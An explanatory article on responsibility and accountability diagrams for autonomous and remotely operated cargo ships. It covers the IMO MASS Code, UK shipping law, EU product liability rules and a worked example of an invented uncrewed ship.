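# Responsibility and accountability diagrams for automated ships

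## What responsibility and accountability diagrams show

A maritime autonomous surface ship (autonomous ship) can operate to some degree without people controlling it on board. Some of these ships steer themselves for part of a voyage. Others are controlled by a person in a remote operations centre, a site ashore from which people watch or control ships. Work that a few officers used to do in one room is now divided among more people, several companies and software. Responsibility diagrams and accountability diagrams show how it is divided. A responsibility diagram links actors to their duties and to the decisions they have a right to take. An accountability diagram links actors to the decisions and outcomes for which they must answer. Designers can draw both before the ship is built, and investigators can consult them after an accident.

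### From the bridge to the shore

On an ordinary cargo ship, the master commands. An officer of the watch takes charge of navigation for several hours at a time, keeps a lookout and calls the master when something looks wrong. Equipment assists the crew, with radar displaying other ships and the autopilot holding a heading. Maritime law holds the master answerable for the ship's safe operation, so after an accident it is fairly clear whom to question first. Ross Macfarlane of MASSPeople told the marine engineers' institute IMarEST (2024) that a crew member who neglected a job may share the responsibility, but that responsibility always comes back to the master, "the accountable figure on location".

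Even on this bridge, who has to do what depends on more than the equipment. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) uses the autopilot as an example. When there are obstacles nearby, the officer has to keep judging whether it is still safe to leave the autopilot on. When the water ahead is clear for long enough, or an anti-collision radar will raise an alert in good time, the officer can trust the autopilot and attend to something else. The autopilot does exactly the same thing in all these cases, so its specification cannot show who has to be paying attention.

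When a ship has no crew aboard, people in a remote operation centre ashore do the work. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) divides this work between two grades of remote operator, a person in the centre who watches or controls one or more ships. Operators at the operational grade may act as officer of the watch but not as master. Those at the management grade may be master, and whoever takes that role has overriding authority over the ship. These roles resemble those on a ship's bridge, but the operator also has to monitor the connection between centre and ship, which no bridge officer had to do. The document does not yet cover engineers. In *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) planned training for engineers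 and system administrators ashore as well as navigators.

How much of the navigating the operator does depends on the mode. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) distinguishes remote control, in which the operator handles the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator steps in only when needed. Some supervising operators stand by until the system signals that it needs help. They can do their job only if the software raises the alert and the link carries it, so the software supplier and the link provider now have a part in keeping the watch. The owner also has a part, because under the agency's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, the owner or operating company works out how many remote operators a vessel needs. An overstretched operator may have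 had no say in that number.

Myhre (2020) suggested defining an autonomous system as one in which accountability moves from a person on the spot, such as the captain, to a remote person, such as the creator of the control system. In practice, the shift will probably be less clear-cut. Rødseth and Wennersberg expect the law to keep requiring a captain somewhere, with some control over the ship. In that case, the diagram would include both the captain and the creator.

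### Responsibility, authority, accountability, liability

A useful diagram distinguishes responsibility from accountability, though people use the words interchangeably in conversation. Responsibility is a task or duty that belongs to a role before anything happens. For example, the remote operator on watch has a duty to monitor the connection with the ship, even on days when the connection works without interruption.

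Authority is the right to make a decision or overrule one. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a 2024 draft of the MASS Code, the International Maritime Organization's safety code for autonomous ships, under which any change to the voyage plan needed the master's approval. Under such a rule, an operator who wants to take a shorter route inside a sandbank has to ask the master first. The Organization adopted the code in May 2026, but it is not yet mandatory.

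Accountability means having to explain an outcome afterwards and bear the consequences. If the master approves the shorter route and the ship runs aground, the master has to account for the approval. Liability means being exposed to punishment or a compensation claim under the law. If leaking fuel pollutes fishing grounds, the fishermen may claim against the shipowner, even if the owner didn't know about the sandbank.

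A role can have one of these without the others. Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* describes managers who must cut their department's costs while somebody else decides on staffing, and calls this "responsibility without authority". A remote operator who had to keep a ship safe but could not slow it down without permission would be in the same position.

The word "responsible" needs some further sorting. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

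- Causal: the actor was a cause of what happened, though perhaps not the only or the main one.
- Role: the actor has tasks or duties that come with a position.
- Legal: the actor is liable to punishment or to pay compensation for what happened.
- Moral: what happened was the actor's own doing, and others may be right to blame the actor for it.

Only part of this list applies to software. It can cause a collision and it can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues give it no legal or moral duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. A diagram can therefore include the navigation system in a chain of causes, but any line of accountability has to end at a person or an institution.

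### What the nodes and arrows stand for

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses diagrams with three kinds of node. Actors may be AI-based systems, individuals or institutions. Rectangles show what the actors are responsible for, such as a task, a decision or a failure to act. A document symbol marks a resource, which is anything that one actor produces and another relies on. Arrows from actors to rectangles are labelled with the sense of responsibility, to distinguish a "task role" from a "legal duty", for example. Other arrows show that an actor uses a resource, ranks below another actor or acts in another actor's place.

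Their simplest example is a self-driving car. Its software watches for pedestrians in its path and produces a warning, which a safety driver uses to intervene. A diagram of these tasks drawn before any accident is a responsibility diagram. If the warning is poor and the car hits someone, Ryan and colleagues keep the boxes and change the labels. The software's arrow can now only be labelled "causal", but the driver's arrow, which leads to a late intervention, may be labelled "accountable" or "liable".

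Ryan and colleagues did the same with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The redrawn diagram marks the collision warning as late and links it to the company's insufficient risk analysis and its failure to monitor the driver's attention. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and no court tested the company's liability. The researchers already had the accident report when they drew the diagram, so the example is evidence that the notation can express such a chain, but not that a diagram would have exposed the weakness beforehand.

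Sommerville prefers to draw two diagrams, one showing who carries out each process and the other showing who gets the blame or the credit. In the first, a filled square on the line means that the actor normally does the work, and an empty square means that the actor takes over when something exceptional happens. In the second, a circle joins an actor to a goal, and the evidence that would show whether the actor did what the goal required appears beside it. In a hospital that Sommerville describes, the bed manager is accountable for every incoming patient getting a bed, but an admissions secretary allocates the beds. Similarly, a master ashore might be accountable for keeping in contact with the ship while the remote operator does the monitoring, with the connection log as evidence. The empty square is probably the most useful of these symbols for an autonomous ship, because much of the work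 left for people is dealing with exceptional circumstances.

### The names are not standard

Responsibility diagrams mostly appear in the literature under other names. Ryan and colleagues call them "responsibility models" and use them both before and after an accident. Sommerville calls them "responsibility assignment models". Sommerville's closest equivalent to an accountability diagram is the "consequential responsibility model", which people draw up in advance. Sommerville also uses "authority" more widely, to include whoever judges whether an actor has properly carried out a responsibility.

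The RACI matrix (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), a table common in project management, gives "responsible" and "accountable" different meanings again. Saager, Kruse and Naumann (2024), in *Who is Responsible for What?*, apply it to a control centre for trains. Their responsible actor does the task, and their accountable actor makes sure it gets finished or signs it off, so a person can be accountable even when nothing goes wrong. However, the paper uses the words inconsistently. It defines the responsible person as the one who is legally responsible, but its worked example makes the rail signaller accountable because the signaller bears legal responsibility. This matters for ships because Saager and colleagues report that the European Maritime Safety Agency's study of remote operations centres also used RACI.

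Maritime researchers do not agree on what "accountability" means either. Myhre, Hellandsvik and Petersen (2019) proposed defining autonomy by responsibility instead of by what a system can do. In the slides *Safety for Autonomous Ships*, Petersen (2019) called a system autonomous "if it can legally accept accountability for an operation", which no system can do on Porter and colleagues' view. Petersen also listed unresolved problems, including how to split accountability among designers, operators, authorities and certification agencies. A note from the Finnish *MASS 2020 Workshop* (2020) includes "rights" in accountability, which brings it closer to authority. Research on software made of many cooperating programs offers a more useful idea. In *Accountability in multi-agent organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022) base accountability on responsibility, which is a good reason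 to draw the responsibility diagram first.

### An invented ship and a first diagram

In this example, a cargo ship with nobody aboard travels at 12 knots, leaving harbour through a fairway (the marked channel to the sea) and continuing along an open coast. One remote operator watches it and two other ships. Rødseth and Wennersberg allow for six ships per operator, with colleagues in a back office to take the harder incidents, but even three may be too many. *Foundation models on the bridge* reported no known published demonstration, as of December 2025, that one operator can robustly supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

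Eight actors have a part in the ship's safety, besides the navigation system itself:

| Actor | Part in the voyage |
|---|---|
| Remote operator | Watches the three ships and takes control when necessary |
| Centre supervisor | Runs the shift and can reassign ships among operators |
| Master ashore | Commands the ship from the centre |
| Owner | Pays for maintenance and decides how many operators there are |
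| Shipbuilder | Installs and tests the equipment as a whole |
| Supplier of the navigation system | Designs the software that steers and avoids collisions |
| Communications provider | Carries data between ship and centre |
| Flag state | The country that registers the ship and enforces the rules on it |

The operator here holds the operational grade, so the master must be someone else. The supervisor is also a separate person. The Japanese research association JSTRA has a similar arrangement, in which a first-level operator watches for signs of danger and reports them to a second-level operator.

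A first responsibility diagram needs only four links:

- The navigation system has the task of keeping clear of other vessels.
- The remote operator has the duty of taking over when the system raises an alert.
- The master ashore has the authority to change the voyage plan and to overrule the remote operator.
- The communications provider has a duty, under its contract with the owner, to keep the connection running.

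This division of responsibilities leaves nobody clearly responsible for warning nearby vessels if the ship loses its connection to shore off the open coast. The navigation system keeps steering, but the operator can no longer take over, the master has nobody aboard to give orders to, and the provider is busy restoring the service. The crew of a fishing boat crossing ahead would not know that the ship is out of contact. On a crewed ship, the officer of the watch would radio a warning, even if nobody had written that down as a duty. Here the operator notices the failure first, but an operator who speaks through the ship's own radio can't use it without the connection. The supervisor could telephone the coastguard, and the supplier could have built in an automatic broadcast if anyone had asked for one. Each of them can reasonably assume that giving the warning is someone else's job.

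Sommerville calls this "unassigned responsibility". It is easy to miss, and it arises most often when designers think only about what normally happens. Porter and colleagues work through a fatal collision after such a loss of connection, in which the other crew can see the ship's position, course and speed on a tracking system but not what it is going to do. They add a box for raising an alarm only at the last stage, when they ask whether the remote operator could have done anything else. On the invented ship, an investigator would have to add the same box after a collision and would find no duty in the responsibility diagram to connect it to. Designers could assign that duty before the ship sails by adding one arrow, for instance from the centre supervisor to a telephone call to the coastguard.

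## What maritime law says about who commands and who answers

The designers of the hypothetical ship can give the job of warning nearby vessels to anyone able to do it. They have less freedom with most other duties, because the law already assigns them to particular actors. That law comes from treaties, International Maritime Organization (IMO) codes, national statutes and general rules on defective products. Nearly all of it was written for crewed ships, so it is often unclear how words such as "master" and "crew" apply to people in an office.

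### The MASS Code and its legal force

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory instrument, so its provisions use the verb "should". It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and to the remote operations centres that serve them, but only where the flag state considers compliance with the existing rules "impracticable or insufficient". Governments may also use it, as far as practicable, for ships of less than 500 gross tonnage.

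The Code supplements the existing treaties, and autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS and the other mandatory instruments, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The same announcement gives the timetable for a mandatory version. In December 2026 the committee is due to begin planning an "experience-building phase", in which states try out the Code. Work on the mandatory text follows in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). A ship delivered in 2027 would normally still be trading on either date, so its designers have good reason to treat the Code's recommendations as requirements.

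Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the Code treats responsibility mainly as an operational matter and does not settle civil or criminal liability. The Code can therefore supply many of the arrows in a responsibility diagram, but an accountability diagram also needs other law.

### The master

Under the Code, the master must be human and is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master should have the means to intervene, and may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. A master who takes over from ashore should first have enough time to understand the situation and get to know the ship and the centre.

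The master may command from ashore unless there are "crew or persons on board", in which case the master should be on board too. This makes sense for a ship with a small maintenance crew, but it causes trouble for an empty one. Suppose the invented ship picks up two people from a sinking yacht. The master should now be on board with them, but is at a desk a hundred kilometres away. The Code's chapter on rescue seems to be written for this situation, since it calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew and a way for rescued people to talk to the centre. The same difficulty arises when a harbour pilot or a repair technician comes aboard. The drafters presumably had in mind people who travel with the ship, but the wording is broader than that.

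The duty to rescue is one of the harder duties to transfer to people ashore. Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges flag states to make masters help people in danger at sea, where this is reasonable. The Code keeps this duty with the master and calls for a plan specific to each ship. Neves da Luz notes that appointing a master achieves nothing here unless the ship is also designed to pick people up.

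Like the 2024 draft, the adopted text also requires the master to approve the voyage plan and any change to it. The navigation system may depart from the planned route within preset limits, and should alert the master if conditions call for deviating from the plan. On the invented ship, a small swerve around a buoy would therefore not need the master's approval.

It is less clear which tasks the master may delegate. The company's safety procedures should preserve the master's overriding authority, but according to IMO's record, the committee decided in May 2026 that the Code needed no separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage". The master of the invented ship cannot watch it around the clock and will have to leave much of the work to the remote operator. The designers have to write down how the two divide the work, because there is no international list to copy.

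### Whether one master may command several ships

According to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group* (2023), a group drawn from three IMO committees accepted that one master could be responsible for several autonomous ships at once, under conditions the committees would work out later. Two years later, the committees had not set those conditions. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission from Germany with other states and seafarers' organisations, noted that the draft Code had no provision on the subject. It proposed leaving the question to the experience-building phase.

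The adopted Code neither permits nor forbids one person serving as master of several ships. It requires each ship to have one master at any given time, but does not limit how many ships a master can have. Other provisions clearly cover centres that look after several ships. Such a centre should have a separate safe-manning document for each ship, and every flag state concerned should approve its plan for sharing out the watches. If a flag state approved a centre for one ship, the approval may need to be reviewed when a second is added.

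Emergencies are the strongest argument against a shared master. When an emergency alarm goes off, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. If the master of three ships is dealing with a fire on one, the other two still need somebody in command. Another master could take over but would need time to learn what is happening. The invented ship can therefore share a master only if the flag state of every ship involved accepts it, and the diagram should name a relief master for each vessel.

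### The company, the centre and the remote operator

Under the International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, the "company" is the owner or whoever has taken over the ship's operation from the owner. The company must maintain a safety management system, a set of written procedures for running the ship safely. Under the MASS Code, those procedures extend to the remote operations centre, and the company should document the division of tasks between itself, the centre and the ship. A separate business may run the centre under its own safety management system. The remote operator's employer may then have no stake in the ship, and the diagram needs one more actor.

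Each centre should hold a certificate for every ship it operates. The safe-manning document should state whether each post is on board or ashore. UK guidance leaves the company to work out how many remote operators a vessel needs, but under the Code the flag state must be satisfied with that number.

IMO changed its approach to qualifications while drafting. Marine Link reported an earlier common position that the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, does not apply to masters and operators ashore, so the Code would have to cover them. Under IMO's adopted text, remote operators should be qualified to at least the STCW level, with extra training in remote operations and in the particular ship. A flag state may also treat the remote operations centre as "directly associated" with the bridge, so that STCW watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation objected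 that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to decide that. Because each flag state makes its own choice, an operator who watches ships under two flags could be subject to two sets of watchkeeping rules during one shift.

Under the Code, operators who manage the ship should understand what its systems report, check the systems' decisions where appropriate, and always be ready to take over. They should get "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. Nobody should give them a duty that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre, a rule that designers could easily overlook. For example, operators should not be responsible for warning other vessels after a loss of connection if their only radio is the one on the ship.

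The Code does not assign that warning to anyone else either. A ship that can no longer operate within its limits should enter a "fallback state", a pre-planned condition such as waiting at anchor. It should be able to notify its own crew and remote operators when it does, and its response should avoid harm to other ships. The centre should have the means to communicate with outsiders, but no provision requires a named person to call the fishing boat.

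Much of this allocation goes into the concept of operations, a document that describes the ship and how people will run it. The flag state bases its approval on this document. For each mode of operation, it should identify which functions are autonomous or remote, which human or software "agent" performs them, who supervises, and where everyone is. This is close to a responsibility diagram in prose, but the Code's template has no place to record who is accountable when the allocation turns out badly.

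### The collision regulations with nobody aboard

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (1972) place most duties on the vessel. For example, every vessel must keep a proper look-out, and one that has to give way must keep well clear of the other. The regulations do not exempt vessels without people on board. Under the MASS Code, autonomous ships should also comply with these rules and have no privilege over conventional ships.

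Since a court cannot fine or imprison a ship, the law also has to pick out people. Under Rule 2, nothing in the regulations excuses the vessel's "owner, master or crew" from the consequences of failing to comply with them. The invented ship still has an owner and a master, but it is doubtful whether an operator ashore counts as crew. Separately, the look-out rule requires a look-out "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. Cameras and microphones would have to supply both, and the regulations do not specify whether that is enough. The MASS Code calls for "adequate situational awareness" from the navigation system, but it is not mandatory and cannot amend a treaty.

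Under Britain's Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996, the owner, the master and "any person for the time being responsible for the conduct of the vessel" can all be guilty of an offence if a ship breaches the collision rules. Each has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions.

The quoted phrase does not require the person to be on board, so it probably covers a remote operator who is steering the ship. It is harder to apply when the navigation system is steering and the operator is busy with one of the other two ships. A prosecutor could argue that supervising the ship makes the operator responsible for its conduct. The operator could reply that the owner's staffing plan made closer attention impossible, which would also support the defence of reasonable precautions. The software supplier is not on the list, although it may have written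 the code for the manoeuvre that broke the rules.

### Unsafe ships under UK law

The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a master as including anyone, other than a pilot, "having command or charge of a ship". The definition does not require the master to be aboard. But a seaman is someone who works on board, so offences that apply only to masters and seamen may not cover a remote operator who is not the master.

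Under section 98, a ship is "dangerously unsafe" if it is unfit to go to sea without serious danger to human life. If such a ship is in a UK port, or is a UK ship in any other port, the master and the owner each commit an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison. A ship may be unfit because of faulty equipment or undermanning, among other reasons. The Act also counts "any other matter relevant to the safety of the ship", which probably covers an understaffed control room even if that is not clearly undermanning of the ship. It is a defence that appropriate arrangements were in place to make the ship fit before it sailed.

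Section 100 requires the owner to take all reasonable steps to make sure the ship is operated safely, and it is the most natural basis for prosecuting an owner who assigned too many ships to one operator. Under section 98, an outside manager who has agreed to take on the owner's safety responsibilities takes the owner's place. Under section 100, that manager has the duty alongside the owner, and each must do what is reasonable for them. A company that runs the remote operations centre could fall under either section, depending on its contract, so whoever draws the accountability diagram needs to read the contract first.

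The UK already has specific rules for small vessels with nobody aboard. Edition 3 of its Workboat Code, in force since 13 December 2023, covers workboats and pilot boats under 24 metres and includes an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels. This helps operators of survey boats, but a cargo ship is normally much too long to qualify. Its owner would have to agree the arrangements with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency under the ordinary rules for ships, with the MASS Code as guidance.

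### The flag state and the classification society

Article 94 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships that fly its flag. This includes ensuring that each ship is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. For an autonomous ship, the flag state would do this largely by approving the design, the centre and the manning. Neves da Luz warns against treating the Code as the generally accepted international standard that Article 94 requires flag states to follow, because it is still voluntary. But states' practice under the Code may shape what people come to regard as reasonable.

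Flag states often leave surveys and certificates to a classification society, a body that certifies a ship's construction and equipment. The MASS Code allows this for both the ship and the centre. The societies' international association, IACS (2026), contributed definitions and technical material to the Code, so its members will certify ships against rules they helped to write. Under SOLAS, a flag state that delegates a survey still guarantees that the survey is complete.

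Courts have disagreed about what a classification society owes to third parties. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a society's surveyor had let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the society owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo. In 2012, however, France's highest court upheld the conviction of the society RINA over oil pollution from the tanker *Erika*. The accountability line to a classification society may therefore be strong in one country and very weak in another.

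### Software suppliers and product liability

Under the Code, those who develop, deploy or operate software share a duty to make sure that it works properly and that others can audit it and trace it to them. The Code does not divide this duty among them. If the owner postpones an update that the supplier recommends, both contribute to the result, and only their contract is likely to show who should have acted.

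Product liability law is stricter with suppliers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately. The only general exception for software is for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the supplier was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

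The supplier of the navigation system also remains responsible after delivery. As long as the software remains under its control, the supplier is liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety. It cannot contract out of this liability towards an injured person. The shipbuilder may also be liable, as the manufacturer of the ship that contains the software.

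The directive covers only part of a shipping accident. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for professional purposes. If the invented ship hit a fishing boat, an injured fisherman could claim against the supplier for the injury but not for the boat. The shipowner could not use the directive at all. Businesses still have to rely on contracts and on proving negligence. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes a similar liability for goods, but it is uncertain whether that includes software supplied on its own.

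### Who should answer when no master is aboard

The IMO's solution is to keep the role of master and move it ashore. This fits the existing treaties and gives investigators an obvious person to question. The main objection is what Neves da Luz calls a "capability gap", in which a person has a responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. A master ashore depends on other people to run the communications link, write the software and set the staffing level, and naming a master doesn't fix problems with any of these.

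EU rules require an airline to appoint an "accountable manager", who has the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for its activities and carry them out in line with the rules. In a shipping company, a senior person in the same post would answer for staffing decisions, such as giving one operator three ships. The nearest equivalent today is the "designated person ashore" under the International Safety Management Code, who monitors safety and has direct access to top management but need not control any money. An accountable manager would be a poor choice to answer for a bad turn in the fairway, because they would probably have known nothing about it. Airlines still have a pilot in command, and Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a ship to have a master. It would be sensible for a shipping company to have both posts, with the manager answering for resources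 and the master for command.

Myhre suggests that accountability should move to the creator of the control system. This would hold accountable the people who can correct the software, but they do not decide whether a ship sails in fog with half the shift off sick. At the May 2026 session, one state asked the committee to stress liability, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with more autonomy. Strict liability would make it easier to compensate victims, but it would do less to show a company which of its people had failed to do what.

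None of these proposals settles what happens when centres in different countries share a voyage. Suppose a centre in one country watches the invented ship by day and hands it over to a centre in another country at night. Under IMO's Code, the ship's flag state, or a body it recognises, certifies both centres for that ship, and only one place may have control at a time. The countries where the centres are located may have their own licensing rules, but the Code gives them no specific role. If a flag state withdraws a centre's certificate, it should review the other certificates it has issued to that centre, but the Code has no provision for telling other flag states whose ships the centre also runs.

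Jurisdiction over the people is just as uncertain. Article 94 gives the flag state jurisdiction over the ship's "master, officers and crew", and a remote operator abroad may be none of these. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* shows that centres outside the flag state were already on the group's agenda, but the adopted Code has no rule on which country may discipline such an operator. Until states agree on a rule, the owner can at least use contracts to require both centres to keep records and make their staff available to the flag state's investigators.

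| Actor | Main duty | Legal source | What remains unassigned or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | Safe operation at all times; approving the voyage plan; helping people in distress | MASS Code; Law of the Sea Convention, Article 98; Merchant Shipping Act 1995, section 98 | Which tasks the master may delegate; whether one master may command several ships |
| Owner or operating company | Safe procedures, enough staff and reasonable steps towards safe operation | International Safety Management Code; Merchant Shipping Act 1995, sections 98 and 100 | Which senior person answers for staffing and budget |
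| Remote operator | Supervising the ship and being ready to take over; complying with the collision rules when responsible for the ship's conduct | MASS Code; 1996 collision regulations | Whether the operator is "crew"; who is responsible for the ship's conduct while software steers; who warns nearby vessels if the connection fails |
| Manufacturer or software supplier | Software that others can audit and trace; compensation for injury from a defective product | MASS Code; EU Directive 2024/2853 | How suppliers and owners divide responsibility for updates; most losses to businesses |
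| Flag state | Effective control of the ship; approval of the ship, its centres and its manning | Law of the Sea Convention, Article 94; SOLAS; MASS Code | Jurisdiction over operators abroad; the role of the country where the centre stands |
| Classification society | Surveys and certificates on the flag state's behalf | SOLAS; MASS Code | What the society owes to third parties, which varies by country |

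## Listing the actors and assigning each duty

The law specifies what the master and the owner of the invented ship must achieve, but seldom who should do the work, so the designers have to decide that. They can do so in four steps: list the actors, list the duties, link each duty to an actor, and look for faults. Sommerville divides the same work into seven steps and ends by checking that the diagram of who does the work agrees with the diagram of who gets the blame. Designers will probably have to repeat the steps, because a fault is often an actor or a duty that nobody listed.

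### Listing the actors

It is tempting to list the people who touch the controls and stop there. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2023), in *The application of a system-based risk management framework and social network analysis*, looked much further out and mapped everyone who influences the safety of autonomous ships in the UK. They used a framework by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, which arranges actors in levels. Laws and policies pass down through the levels, and reports of problems pass back up. The version for ships has eight:

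| Level | Examples from the UK map |
|---|---|
| International committees | International Maritime Organization; the classification societies' association |
| National committees | Maritime UK; the industry working group that wrote a voluntary code of practice |
| Government | Department for Transport; UK Hydrographic Office |
| Regulators | Maritime and Coastguard Agency; Defence Maritime Regulator |
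| Industry | Ship manufacturers; research centres; technology companies |
| Resource providers and management | Training centres; interface designers; maintenance providers |
| End users | Remote operators |
| Equipment and environment | The ship and its automated systems; the weather |

Designers can use the levels to look for missing actors. The invented ship has eight actors so far, and none of them trains the operators or repairs the equipment. A training centre has little to do with any particular voyage, but the ship cannot sail for long without a maintenance contractor, so the contractor goes on the list.

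Lynch and colleagues drafted their map from government documents, organisations' websites and the code of practice, and then showed it to three experts in turn. The second expert, who came mainly from defence, added one actor and 27 links. The third, who knew the regulators and committees, added 14 actors and 92 links. The finished map has 60 actors and 298 links, so the last reviewer supplied almost a quarter of the actors. A designer who works only from documents will probably miss a similar share. A fourth expert might well have added more, and Lynch and colleagues accept that their choice of experts may have influenced the result.

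They then measured how well connected each actor was. One measure, "sociometric status", adds an actor's outgoing and incoming links and divides the total by the number of other actors. Remote operators had 8 links out and 11 in, which gives 19/59, or 0.32. Lynch and colleagues called an actor "key" if it scored at least 0.28, which was one standard deviation above the average. The seven key actors were manufacturers, research centres, technology companies, the ships, their operators, the Department for Transport and the industry working group. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency scored only 0.25, but it counted as key on a second measure, which reflects how few steps separate an actor from all the others. Lynch and colleagues concluded that industry had a lot of influence, that regulators had too little, and that the system relied too heavily on the operator.

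They also drew a future network, in which regulators had issued rules specifically for autonomous ships. It has two more actors and 54 more links, most of them running from the two regulators. The agency's outgoing links rise from 7 to 28, and its score rises to 0.66, the highest in the network. This increase follows from the links the researchers chose to add. The comparison illustrates what regulation might change, but it is not evidence that the ships would be safer.

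A bigger problem with using these scores to decide who is responsible is that every link counts the same, whether it stands for a binding regulation or membership of a trade body. As a result, the International Maritime Organization does not rank as a key actor in either network, although the agency enforces its rules. Lynch and colleagues recognise this and suggest weighting the links in future. Until someone does, designers should use the map to find actors and ignore the ranking.

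Even a complete list of actors can leave a duty unassigned. Lynch and colleagues recount an analysis of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry that sank in 2014. One organisation knew the ferry's weight limit and another knew how much it was carrying, but they did not communicate, so nobody enforced the limit. Any list of actors would have included both organisations, but neither had a duty to compare the load with the limit.

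### Listing the duties

Some duties come from laws and codes, but many more come from the crew's daily work. *Identification of a task based implementation path for unmanned autonomous ships* notes that people on any ship do a wide range of tasks every day, and that each task needs a replacement before the ship can sail with nobody aboard. The study examines which tasks are worth replacing together and in what order. Both people and machines can serve as replacements. Software can watch for other ships, an operator ashore can talk to the harbour authority, and a technician can change the filters in port. Some tasks, such as cooking, are no longer needed without a crew aboard.

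Repair duties are much harder to move ashore. The thesis *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective* gives the severely restricted opportunities for repair at sea as one reason why reliability is "a very serious obstacle" for unmanned ships. Its case studies show that duplicate machinery can make failure significantly less likely, but only up to a point, because one cause can disable both the machine and its spare. A crew's duty to repair a pump at sea therefore becomes several duties ashore: inspecting the pump before departure, replacing parts before they wear out, and deciding which faults the ship may sail with.

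Watchkeeping rules need a different treatment, because they describe a result and leave the method to a trained person. Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires a look-out good enough for "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision". An officer on the bridge does this with eyes, ears, radar and experience, and has never had to separate them. Designers have to, because different equipment will do each part. Going through the rule phrase by phrase gives a list of functions for the invented ship:

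- "At all times": the sensors must run continuously, and something must notice when one of them stops working.
- "By sight": cameras must cover the water around the ship, and software must pick out objects and classify them as vessels, buoys, birds and so on.
- "Hearing": microphones must pick up horns and bells, and someone or something must recognise them.
- "All available means": the ship must also use radar and the position signals that other vessels broadcast.
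- "Full appraisal": the software must combine all this into one picture, work out which vessels might come too close, and pass the doubtful cases to a person.

Even this list leaves out some necessary work, because the rule depends on a healthy officer and a clean window. On a crewed ship, the officer wipes the window, and a doctor has already tested the officer's eyesight. The equivalent duties on the invented ship are keeping the cameras clean and deciding how often the classifier may be wrong. Designers can find such duties by asking what each function depends on. Similarly, Ryan and colleagues list the people and tasks involved in operating a system, then add the development work behind each one.

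Sommerville gives no rule for how finely to divide duties, but warns that very detailed models are hard to read and imply that there is only one proper way to do the job. It is reasonable to divide a duty if two actors could end up with parts of it. If one technician will always clean all the cameras, "clean the cameras" can stay as one box.

### Linking each duty to an actor

In Sommerville's notation, a broad responsibility becomes one or more goals, and double arrows lead from each goal to smaller goals. Processes represent the work, and single arrows show their order. Names in angle brackets are roles, underlined names are automated systems, and a diamond marks whoever has authority over someone else's work.

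Actors often share a duty, and Sommerville distinguishes three ways of sharing it. Under joint responsibility, the actors agree among themselves who does what. Under divided responsibility, who acts depends on the circumstances, as when a junior doctor treats patients at night but must call a senior colleague for difficult cases. Under delegated responsibility, one actor hands over the work but still gets the blame if it goes wrong. On the invented ship, the lookout duty is mostly delegated. The master ashore remains responsible for the ship's safe operation, while the navigation system and the remote operator keep watch.

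Sharing a duty is riskier when the actors work for different organisations. They may have a contract, but Sommerville observes that it is often too vague, and that the parties may find out what it means only in court, after a failure. This could easily happen on the invented ship, whose owner, software supplier and maintenance contractor are separate companies.

Porter and colleagues propose that a well-assigned duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. If the designers of the invented ship wrote "the remote operator keeps a proper lookout for all three ships", that duty would meet none of these four criteria.

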